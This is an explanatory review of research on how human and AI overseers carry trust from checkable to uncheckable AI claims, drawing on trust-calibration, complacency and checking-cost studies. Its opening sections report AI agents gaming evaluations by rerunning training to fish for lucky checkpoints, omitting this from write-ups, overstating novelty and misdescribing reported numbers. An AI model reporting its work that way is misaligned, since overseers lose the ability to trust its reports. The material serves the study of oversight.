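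*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a better way of training language models. The evaluators compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that the two main models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the evaluators excluded gains from outside the task and allowed for its slower training.

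Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, so that some would score well by chance, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the results. In its notes, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye note that these descriptions weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods did little, already existed, or both. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have exposed these omissions.

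The test covered one task with few submissions, and the evaluators couldn't tell how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused. They also didn't give the same models an equally hard task that was easy to check. The test therefore shows unreliable reporting on difficult research, but it doesn't measure whether the models are less reliable when their work is hard to check.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced individual numbers in papers that nine AI agents had written on fifteen open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. The researchers labelled a sample of numbers from 18 papers by hand, comparing them with the files the agents had left behind. Of the 211 numbers that reported results, 158 were properly supported. Only six of the other 53 were missing from the files. The remaining 47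 were in the files, but the papers misdescribed them, for example by reporting the baseline's score as the new method's or a single run's result as an average. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already certified, so 53 in 211 is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

A spot check can miss these errors. The obvious test, searching the files for each reported value, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. An AI verifier given the likely sources did better but still accepted 19 of the 53.

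The agent Claude Opus 5.5 may show the kind of gap that makes it dangerous to extend trust from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. The AI judge ran only two or three tests per paper of whether numbers could be traced, mostly on headline results, and this agent failed only 14% of them. But the automatic checker, which covered far more numbers, could certify only 14% of the agent's numbers, compared with 76% for OpenAI's best agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent gets its headline numbers right while much of the rest is no better supported than in weaker agents' papers.

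The gap between 14% and 76% exaggerates the difference between the agents, because the checker often fails to certify numbers that have proper support. In the two hand-labelled samples, an estimated 57% and 72% of uncertified numbers were properly supported. If those rates held for both agents, and 92% of certified numbers were sound, as in the samples, then 62% to 75% of Opus 5.5's numbers would have support, compared with 84% to 87% for OpenAI's agent. But the rates may well differ between agents, and only a larger hand-labelled sample of Opus 5.5's numbers could show whether its headline results are more reliable than the rest.

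### Honesty that carries over

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) used questions with known answers to train models to admit, in a follow-up turn, that an answer they had just given was false. The models became more honest in other situations too. An overseer needs this kind of carry-over for a good record on checkable claims to be informative about uncheckable ones.

The effect depended on how the researchers chose the training examples. It largely disappeared when the false answers were ones the model would not have given on its own. It also largely disappeared on hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, if the researchers trained it to admit every false answer. Training it to admit only the answers it believed were false restored much of the effect. This is probably because a model that believes a wrong answer is not being honest when it calls that answer false. Graders who know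 the truth but not what the model believes could therefore weaken the honesty they want to spread. Even a perfectly honest model will pass on its own mistakes, so honesty that carries over does not remove gaps in reliability caused by uneven ability.

Bottman and Oblomkov found that early training under a good check can protect honesty later. They first rewarded a model only for valid proofs, then switched to a different reward. Under the second reward, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% in a model that had skipped the first phase, but never dropped below 67% in the model that had gone through it. Much of this protection probably came from skill, since the first phase raised the model's rate of valid proofs from 66% to 77%, enough for honest attempts to earn more reward than bluffs.

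### Stand-ins for claims nobody can check

As with overseers' verdicts, researchers can measure a system's errors only on stand-in claims, which the usual overseer can't check but an expert, files or a later event can settle. If developers trained the model with graders as capable as those experts, training may already have removed the errors that experts catch, which would make the system look more reliable than it is on claims nobody can check. Impossible tasks can make it look less reliable than it is, because they leave the model no honest way to succeed.

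The graders may also disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge regrade 30 of the agents' papers, and it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, so the ranking depended less on the choice of judge than the pass rate did.

Uncheckable work is often harder too, so lower reliability on it could come from limited ability rather than from training. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to keep the task the same and change only whether the grader can check the answer, as the lottery experiment did with small models.

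Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and count how often it does. So developers must test something related, such as honesty in artificial scenarios, and then judge how well the result predicts the system's behaviour when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues count that judgment among the tasks on which human reviewers are systematically unreliable.

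## How people extend trust from tasks they can judge to tasks they cannot

An overseer who cannot see a gap in reliability can still allow for it by giving a good record less weight when the next claim is harder or comes from another field. In experiments, people do this to some extent, but they often judge the record itself by whether the machine agrees with them, which is a poor substitute for checking.

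### Agreement on tasks people felt sure of

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports the experiment closest to an overseer's situation. Participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, using 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive the person found the date. The events were real, so the researchers knew the answers. For each prediction, participants gave a first answer, saw a model's answer and then gave a final one.

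In a pilot study, 315 other people had made predictions of this kind and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin used the ratings to choose 20 predictions that people felt sure about and 10 that they felt unsure about. Most people in the pilot had confidently chosen the wrong answer on six of the 20.

In the first experiment, 301 people made the 20 confident predictions and then the 10 unsure ones. They got no feedback on whether they or the model had been right. Lu and Yin randomly assigned each person to one of three simulated models, whose predictions the researchers had chosen in advance. Each model got 14 of the first 20 predictions right, but one agreed with most people on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%.

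| Model | Majority and model both right | Both wrong | Only the model right | Only the majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Medium agreement | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High agreement | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The high-agreement model made the same six mistakes as the majority. The low-agreement model got those six right but got six others wrong. All three models gave the same answers on the last ten predictions, seven of them right, so any difference in how much people followed them there had to come from the first 20.

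People followed the model more if it had agreed with them more. When their first answer differed from the model's, participants in Lu and Yin's high-agreement group switched to the model's answer more often than those in the low-agreement group, by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Their final answers also matched the model's more often, by 0.34 standard deviations. Both figures cover all ten later predictions. On the three that the model got wrong, final answers still matched the model's significantly more often after more agreement. Participants also rated the high-agreement model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it was no more accurate than the others.

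This is close to the ideal experiment on leak, except that participants could not check the first 20 predictions either and used their own confidence instead. They also were not told how accurate the model was on the last ten, so it may have been partly reasonable to follow a model more often if it had agreed with them earlier. How much of the effect was leak therefore depends on how well agreement predicts accuracy.

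### Why agreement is not accuracy

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

*ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*

A person who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy, but a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. The same person would agree with a perfect adviser on 70% of questions.

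Most people in the speed-dating experiment were right on 70% of the first 20 predictions. In the high-agreement group, the model matched participants' own first answers 90% of the time. If errors were independent, even a perfect model would not agree with them that often, so this level of agreement was a sign of shared mistakes. In the low-agreement group, the model matched participants' answers 45% of the time. The same assumption would put its accuracy at about 37%, when it was really 70%. Participants could have worked out that something other than accuracy was driving the agreement if they had known how often they were wrong, but the experiment gave them no way to find out.

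Pescetelli and Yeung directly tested whether people confuse the two. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which box held more, and then heard an adviser's opinion. The advisers were simulated people with photographs and recorded voices, so the results concern trust in human advice. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 70% of the time. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

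When the advisers' errors were independent of the participants', people did reasonably well without feedback, in that more accurate advisers had more influence on their answers. In a second experiment, with 46 people, the researchers varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. By design, this adviser agreed on about 79% of the questions the participant had got right and 83% of those they had got wrong, so its agreement was, if anything, slight evidence that the participant was wrong.

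Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did affect how much the advisers influenced participants' answers, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, trust ratings depended mainly on accuracy, though participants still favoured advisers who agreed with them.

A third experiment compared advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, one adviser agreed more often if the participant also felt sure, and another agreed more often if the participant felt unsure. People without feedback rated the first adviser highest, although its lead over the second could have been due to chance. People with feedback rated the first lowest, which was reasonable because support for an answer one already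 feels sure of is less useful than support for a doubtful one. With about two dozen people in each group, these comparisons are less secure than those from the speed-dating experiment, but both experiments suggest that people who can't find out who was right give advisers credit for sharing their confident opinions.

An AI overseer usually has a better check than a feeling of being right. The health official, for example, reran the analysis of the drug data. But many overseers check a claim by asking whether it fits what they already believe, and training on people's approval rewards a system for agreeing with them. The system's record can then look excellent because it and the overseer make the same mistakes.

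### What people do with a stated record

Lu and Yin ran a second experiment with 466 new participants and the same 30 predictions. After the first 20, they told each participant the model's overall accuracy so far, which was either 50% or 80%. They also varied agreement between the same two levels.

Once people learned how accurate the model had been, that accuracy affected how much they relied on it, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a detectable overall effect. People who learned that the model had been right 80% of the time switched to its later answers more than people who learned that it had been right half the time, by 0.32 standard deviations. Everyone saw the same later answers, and Lu and Yin report a similar pattern whether those answers were right or wrong.

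Telling people the accuracy therefore removed one kind of trust transfer and left another that is much easier to defend. Someone who knows only that one model got 80% of 20 predictions right and another got 50% should expect the first to do better on ten more predictions about speed dating. That expectation was wrong here only because the researchers had made the two models' later answers identical. A real overseer could make the same mistake if a system's accuracy on the checked claims were a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

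Among people who learned that the model was 80% accurate, those whose model had often disagreed with them seemed to rely on it more than those whose model had mostly agreed, though this difference could have been chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people doubt themselves when they find out that a model that had often disagreed with them was usually right. If so, a good record could increase reliance both by raising overseers' opinion of the system and by lowering their opinion of their own judgement.

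All this evidence comes from crowd workers who earned $1.50 or less plus a possible $1 bonus, and Lu and Yin warn against assuming that experts making serious decisions would behave the same way. The last ten predictions were also similar to the first 20, since both sets were about speed dating, whereas the health official has to go from statistics to genetics.

### One ability or several

How far people extend trust in a system from one field to another depends on whether they think it has one general ability or several separate ones. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was a human for some participants and an AI for others.

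The AI partners were early language-model systems, variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT. The researchers picked versions that scored close to the human partners on each topic, so that any difference in people's estimates would reflect their beliefs about AI rather than actual performance. Two thirds of the participants saw their own and their partner's true scores after every set, while the rest never saw them.

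Participants without feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Feedback brought these estimates closer to the truth within four to six sets. But even after 15 rounds of feedback, participants rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans.

To study beliefs about separate abilities, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which educational researchers use to analyse test scores. The method treats a score as the result of an ability minus a difficulty. The team applied it to participants' estimates of a partner's performance to infer how much ability each participant attributed to the partner. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted people's later estimates better than one with a single general ability, so people did notice that their partners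 had strengths and weaknesses.

Participants who had seen the true scores expected an AI's abilities on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even though the true correlations between topics were similar for both kinds of partner. The effect was easy to see in people who had one of the less accurate AI partners. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates on all four topics by similar amounts, even on mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. The AI's bad results on other topics had apparently outweighed its better-than-expected results on these two.

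A person who expects an AI's abilities to be highly correlated will assign a low probability to type C, the source that is reliable only where the overseer can check. They will therefore count a good record on checkable claims almost fully towards uncheckable ones. If type C is in fact as likely as type A, most of that transfer is leak.

The experiment supports only part of that argument. Participants estimated scores rather than accepting or rejecting claims, and those who received feedback got it on every topic, so they had no uncheckable topics. The study also dates from January 2023, when few people had used a capable chatbot for long. Experience since then may have taught many users that AI systems are better at some tasks than others, or the much better performance of newer systems may have strengthened the belief in a general ability.

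### Generalising from a single answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a language model from a track record of one answer. People first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. The survey, which did not name any model, collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 standard tests of language models on subjects from law to arithmetic.

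In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate of how a model would do on one question after seeing its answer to the other. For example, seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom is unlikely to affect what people think of its arithmetic. This is some evidence against the idea that people see AI as a single intelligence. One answer mostly affects trust on questions that look related to it. The survey did not test the effect of a long run of correct answers.

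To get more informative data, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs of questions that would change people's minds. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, the final version ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern that depends on what the questions are about.

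That pattern can fit a real model badly. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which people saw a correct answer and became more confident about a second question, which Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, then got wrong. Each of these inferences would have been reasonable about a person. The model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly tracked which footballer was playing where in one problem but not in another that was almost the same. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

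A more capable model can serve its users worse if its successes lead them to trust it on tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. But a user who concludes that the second model is good at mathematics will use it for all three subjects, and if the work is split equally among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

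The researchers looked for this effect in real systems by comparing the beliefs that BERT predicted with the answers of eight language models. They scored each model between 0 and 1 on how well its successes and failures matched those beliefs. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

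The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is too small to mean much, because the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and a program's predictions of what people would believe. It is more worrying that people would give a wrong answer roughly a 60% chance of being right, whichever of the eight models produced it. That follows from a score of about 0.38, because the score weights wrong answers so heavily that it is close to the average doubt people would feel about the questions a model gets wrong. The models are now old, so newer ones might score differently.

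### Similar tasks, harder tasks and other machines

Research on robots shows more clearly when trust spreads from one task to another, because people can watch a robot succeed or fail. In Soh, Xie and colleagues' *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), 32 people watched a real robot doing household tasks and a simulated self-driving car parking and handling traffic. In each setting, they sorted 12 tasks by kind and difficulty, then saw two successes or two failures on tasks of one kind. They then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the machine to do tasks they had not seen.

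Trust spread mostly between tasks of the same kind. After people watched the robot do a household task, their trust in it on an unseen task of the same kind differed by 0.28 points from their trust in it on the watched task, compared with 1.78 points for a task of another kind. A person who had seen the robot pick up a bottle would trust it to pick up a can, but would be less ready to trust it to find its way across a room. Watching one kind of task still changed trust in the other kind.

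After a machine succeeded at one task, people's trust in it carried over more easily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Soh and colleagues also built statistical models in which trust depends on the task. These predicted people's ratings better than existing models that treat trust in a machine as a single number.

Both habits should limit leak in AI oversight, because uncheckable claims are often harder than checkable ones and often belong to another field. But this works only if the overseer notices the difference. The health official may see the genetic method as more statistics, and so as the same kind of task. In Kosmos reports, interpretations appear next to the analyses they interpret, in similar language, so readers may not think of interpretation as a separate and harder kind of work.

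When people extend trust, they don't always distinguish even between broad types of machine. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-device trust transfer*, showed 600 people in Japan an animated video of a self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the video, participants rated their trust in a different machine they had not yet seen working. Half rated another self-driving vehicle, and half rated a drone delivering luggage in a city. Trust rose by about as much for the drone as for the vehicle.

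Every participant watched a success, so the experiment had no comparison group to show how much ratings would have risen just from asking twice. Some participants also said they saw both tasks as automatic driving, so the drone may have seemed less different to them than the researchers intended. The result still suggests that trust can spread between separate systems as well as between one system's tasks. For example, an overseer who has checked one AI product might trust another because both are called "AI".

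Okuoka and colleagues also tried giving the machines on-screen characters with names and voices. In one version, a single character moved from the car to the second machine, and in another, each machine had its own character. People's general trust in the second machine rose less when it had its own character than when the car's character moved to it. But their expectation that the machine would succeed at its task, which is closer to what an overseer has to judge, showed no such difference.

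### Losing trust after an error

People can also lose trust in claims that are sound. Researchers call it *algorithm aversion* when people lose confidence in automated help and reject it even where it would be useful. For example, an overseer who finds a small mistake in an easy part of a report might then reject sound claims in the parts they can't check.

Wrong answers seem to change people's minds more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues used their BERT model to predict how likely a person would be to revise their estimate, using 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures don't measure how much the estimates would change.

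Failures appear to affect trust in other tasks more than successes do, especially when the other tasks are harder. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, people who see a model correctly answer a basic question about colour are unlikely to revise their view of whether it can answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. Vafa and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a general rule. One participant in Soh and colleagues' experiment reasoned similarly, doubting that a robot could follow a moving person after it had failed to get around a stationary object. Across that experiment, though, the tendency for distrust to spread more to harder tasks was not statistically significant.

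A strong reaction to an early error can be sound. In the three-type example, finding a correct claim on the first check raises the expected accuracy on an uncheckable claim by about 2 percentage points, while finding an error lowers it by more than 10. An error has the larger effect because reliable sources rarely make errors on claims the overseer can check, while mediocre ones often do. The same error after 20 correct checks would lower the expected accuracy by less than 0.001, because by then the overseer can almost rule out a mediocre source.

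That calculation treats all checkable claims as equally hard. Giving more weight to errors on very easy claims seems reasonable when judging people, since someone who can't do simple sums is unlikely to be right about calculus. But language models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard. The model that computed the economic quantity then failed at basic arithmetic, and someone who had seen only that failure would have thought the model hopeless. An overseer who judges such a system by human standards will trust it too much after it succeeds at a hard task and too little after it fails at an easy one.

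People also seem to trust a model less when they mistake its correct answers for errors. In their third experiment, Lu and Yin again gave participants no feedback, and varied how sure they felt on the predictions where the model agreed or disagreed with them. Among people who had mostly agreed with the model on predictions they felt sure of, those who also disagreed with it when they felt sure relied on it less afterwards. The differences were modest, at a little under 0.3 standard deviations. Lu and Yin think that when people feel sure of a prediction and the model disagrees, they see an obvious mistake by the model. But by design the model was right in half of the cases where it disagreed with the majority, so some of these apparent mistakes were probably correct answers.

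When participants had mostly agreed with the model on predictions they felt unsure about, confident disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel unsure about a subject may not be alarmed when a model contradicts the few things they do know. This experiment's results are less secure than those of the first two. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin based their analysis on the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight of the first 12 predictions. Selecting people by what happened during an experiment can undo some of the benefit of random assignment.

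In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues gave 22 people a browser tool for checking an article about films against the data behind it. The tool included an automatic AI checker, a chatbot, and tables and charts of the data. Many participants trusted the AI more when several tools gave the same result, and less when the numbers differed. One participant saw the checker give a wrong verdict early on and did not use it again that session.

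It is hard to say whether giving up the checker hurt or helped that person, because it had given good help with true claims but bad help with misleading ones. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with their own on six claims they had placed in the article, counting each claim once for every participant who judged it. The checker matched them in 44 of 45 cases on true claims but in only 12 of 29 on misleading claims, mostly because it passed the misleading claims as correct.

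The article also contained one claim that the data could neither confirm nor refute. Five participants gave a verdict on it, and three correctly called it unverifiable. In all five cases, the checker labelled it either correct or misleading. Anyone who had judged the checker by its record on the true claims would have had no reason to doubt it.

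## How a good record makes people check less

A good record can also lead an overseer to accept false claims that they could have checked. Suppose the health official starts on the twelve checkable claims, finds the first eight correct and approves the other four without checking them. Any error in those four gets through only because the official didn't look for it. By contrast, the official couldn't have settled the claims about genetics that afternoon, however hard they tried.

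More time, or a stronger reason to look, can prevent the first mistake but not the second. However, skipped checks can make the second mistake worse. Suppose the official checks eight of twelve claims, finds no errors, and later remembers the system as having been right all twelve times. If the eight claims were chosen at random, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to 31% at 95% confidence. For twelve clean checks, the limit would be 22%. The official may therefore think the record is stronger than it is and trust the genetic claims more.

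### How monitoring declines

Psychologists call it *complacency* when the operator of an automated system monitors it too little. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a model in which complacency reinforces itself. When the system's output is correct, the operator monitors it less and so notices fewer errors. The operator takes this as a sign that the system is working well and monitors it still less, until eventually it fails and the operator misses the failure.

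The loop can mislead people about how often a system fails. If a system gets one output in 50 wrong, an operator who checks everything finds an error about once every 50 outputs. An operator who checks a tenth of the outputs finds one about once every 500. If the second operator counts every unchecked output as a success, they will think the system is ten times better than it is. Counting only checked outputs gives the right rate, but the second operator will still take ten times as long as the first to notice if the system gets worse.

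Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for an operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured checking directly in a laboratory experiment. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The researchers recorded how much of the available information people looked at to verify the aid's advice. People generally looked at too little, and those who followed false advice tended to have checked least. Exposing people to rare failures of the aid during training made them check more, though still not always enough.

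### One level of trust for a whole system

A good record on one part of a system could reduce checking of all its parts if people don't judge each part separately. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. Researchers call this *system-wide trust*, as opposed to *component-specific trust*, in which people judge each part on its own record.

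*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the journal version of Keller and Rice's study, in which the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable. An operator who averaged a perfect aid with a 75% reliable one would treat both as about 88% reliable, and so would check the perfect aid too much and the weaker one too little. The studies mostly report the first effect, in which a faulty aid lowers users' trust in a good one. Later experiments with four and eight gauges found it too.

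Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those whose story included oxygen masks that dropped by mistake reported less trust in the system that controlled the masks, and in other devices on the plane, such as the autopilot and landing gear. A survey of 120 people about a rental car with a faulty fuel light had similar results. Some of this distrust may be reasonable, since a plane with one neglected system may well have others. Both surveys asked about imaginary situations, and they tested how distrust spreads. There is much less evidence for the opposite case, in which a good aid leads people to trust a bad one too much. In *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez (2022) still described it as unresolved whether users of systems with several automated parts tell the parts apart.

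### How much checking is worth the time

Checking less after a good record is often reasonable. Lijo models how long a worker should spend checking an AI system's draft, given how often the worker thinks such drafts contain an error. The model treats checking as a search. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*1 − e^(−V/κ)*

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The first few minutes therefore find the most, and each further minute finds less. If the worker believes that a share *q* of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is

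*V = κ × ln(q / q†)*

Here *q†* is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. It equals κ divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair a caught one. In Lijo's earlier example, where κ is five minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, *q†* is about 0.85%.

The table applies these formulas to two workers, one who knows the true error rate and one who believes it is a tenth as high.

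| Drafts with an error | Checking time, correct belief | Drafts that go out with an error | Checking time, belief ten times too low | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.85% | 4.3 min | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0.8 min | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 0 min | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |

For the worker with the correct belief, a model that errs in 2% of drafts saves over eleven minutes of checking compared with one that errs in 20%, but the same share of drafts goes out with an error. The worker checks until the chance that an error remains has fallen to 0.85%, and reaches that point sooner with a better model. Fewer errors get through only once the model's own error rate is below 0.85%, when the worker doesn't check at all.

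The worker who trusts the model too much looks more productive. When 20% of drafts contain an error, this worker spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, including the time saved on repairs they never make. But the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Mistrusting the model by the same factor of ten would waste only about seven minutes. Overestimating a system's reliability is therefore the worse mistake in this calculation, and someone else often bears the loss.

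The constant 0.85% depends on the assumed search curve, and with other curves the share of errors that get through changes somewhat as the model improves. Lijo proves that, for any curve, a worker who underestimates the error rate never checks more than one who knows it, and never lets fewer errors through.

### An AI reviewer with a false record

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI overseer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo had inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs and left the others free of errors. The overseer could look up lines in the companies' published accounts, one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so looking up all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

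When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but almost always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, about three quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half of reviews covered every line, and from 10% upwards all reviews did. The model had predicted a gradual increase. A few lookups would have been useful, since a single lookup was enough to find about a third of the errors.

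Lijo then had the reviewer check 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup in every review and let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Skipping the checks would have been right if the rate had really been 3%, because a full check took 27 minutes and would have prevented an expected loss of 18 minutes.

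The false record let errors through only by making the reviewer check less. Lijo also ran a version that gave the reviewer the 3% figure but told it to treat claims about track records as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Across all three versions, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure in the brief all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors that got through were all in briefs where it never looked up such a line.

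This is unusually clear evidence that a good record can cause errors even when the overseer can detect them. But the experiment used one model, with the costs written into its instructions. The reviewer also saw the record as a number, whereas overseers often form an impression from their own checks.

### Consultants who could have done better alone

People can also do worse with an AI system than without one on a task they can do themselves. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4, the AI model in the study, handled badly.

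| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

Since most consultants without AI got the answer right, many of those with GPT-4 could presumably have found its mistake. The group that also received the overview of prompting was the fastest and the least accurate. Lijo calculated that using GPT-4 on this task was worthwhile only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

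The results are consistent with the consultants checking too little because they trusted GPT-4 too much. But Lijo points out that consultants with an accurate view of GPT-4 might also have checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has little consequence for them. The published data don't show which explanation is right. The experiment also didn't vary GPT-4's record, so it can't show that earlier good answers caused the lack of checking.

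### Stated trust and observed checking

Many user studies ask people whether they trust AI output, but their answers may not show how much they check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spent about 15 minutes with CoSLR, a system that helps researchers find and summarise the published studies on a question. CoSLR stops at certain points until the user approves its work, but a single confirmation is enough.

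Afterwards, 22 of the 63 participants (35%) rated their trust in the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking" as high, 22 as neutral and 19 as low. People who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more, but the correlation was modest (0.30). Islam and colleagues did not observe whether anyone skipped a check, and some participants may have taken the question to mean checking beyond the required approvals. The study also didn't measure how accurate the summaries were, so it is unclear whether the high ratings were justified. After 15 minutes, few participants can have had much of a record to judge the system by.

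Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. Two thirds said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, while just over a third said they generally trusted its answers. The correlation between the two was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), so the survey gives no clear evidence that trust reduces checking, though it is compatible with a small effect. The survey measured each with a single question and relied on people's own accounts of what they do. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, which was still too weak to distinguish from zero.

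In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three, while a browser extension recorded which other websites they visited. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources, whether ordinary websites or other AI tools, and more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

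Most people had a fixed habit of checking or not checking. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI website on every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. Checking didn't detectably depend on whether the chatbot's current answer was right or whether its first answer had been. People also consulted other sources about as often on later questions as on earlier ones. The study therefore offers no sign of the monitoring loop, but it was a poor test of it. Six questions leave little time for a habit to change, the chatbot was wrong half the time, and people who didn't check had no easy way to find that out. The researchers also measured trust only after the task, so checking may have influenced the trust ratings.

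Visiting a website also doesn't guarantee a good check. Participants who consulted more AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. This is possibly because Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm them. An overseer whose search seems to confirm a wrong answer may count the claim as checked and add it to the system's record.

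### When checking less is sensible

One could reply that people should check less when errors are rare and do little harm, because checking a nearly perfect system wastes time. In Lijo's own experiment, for example, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. Sonnet reviewed Haiku's work in 20 test cases without any information about Haiku's record, and it checked every line and corrected nothing. This arrangement cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, with no gain in accuracy.

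If the 140 clean briefs count as independent tests, Haiku's error rate is below about 2.1% at 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough. The conclusion depends on an audit of every brief against the companies' accounts. It would not justify skipping checks if Haiku were given harder documents, and an overseer who had stopped checking might not notice that the error rate had risen.

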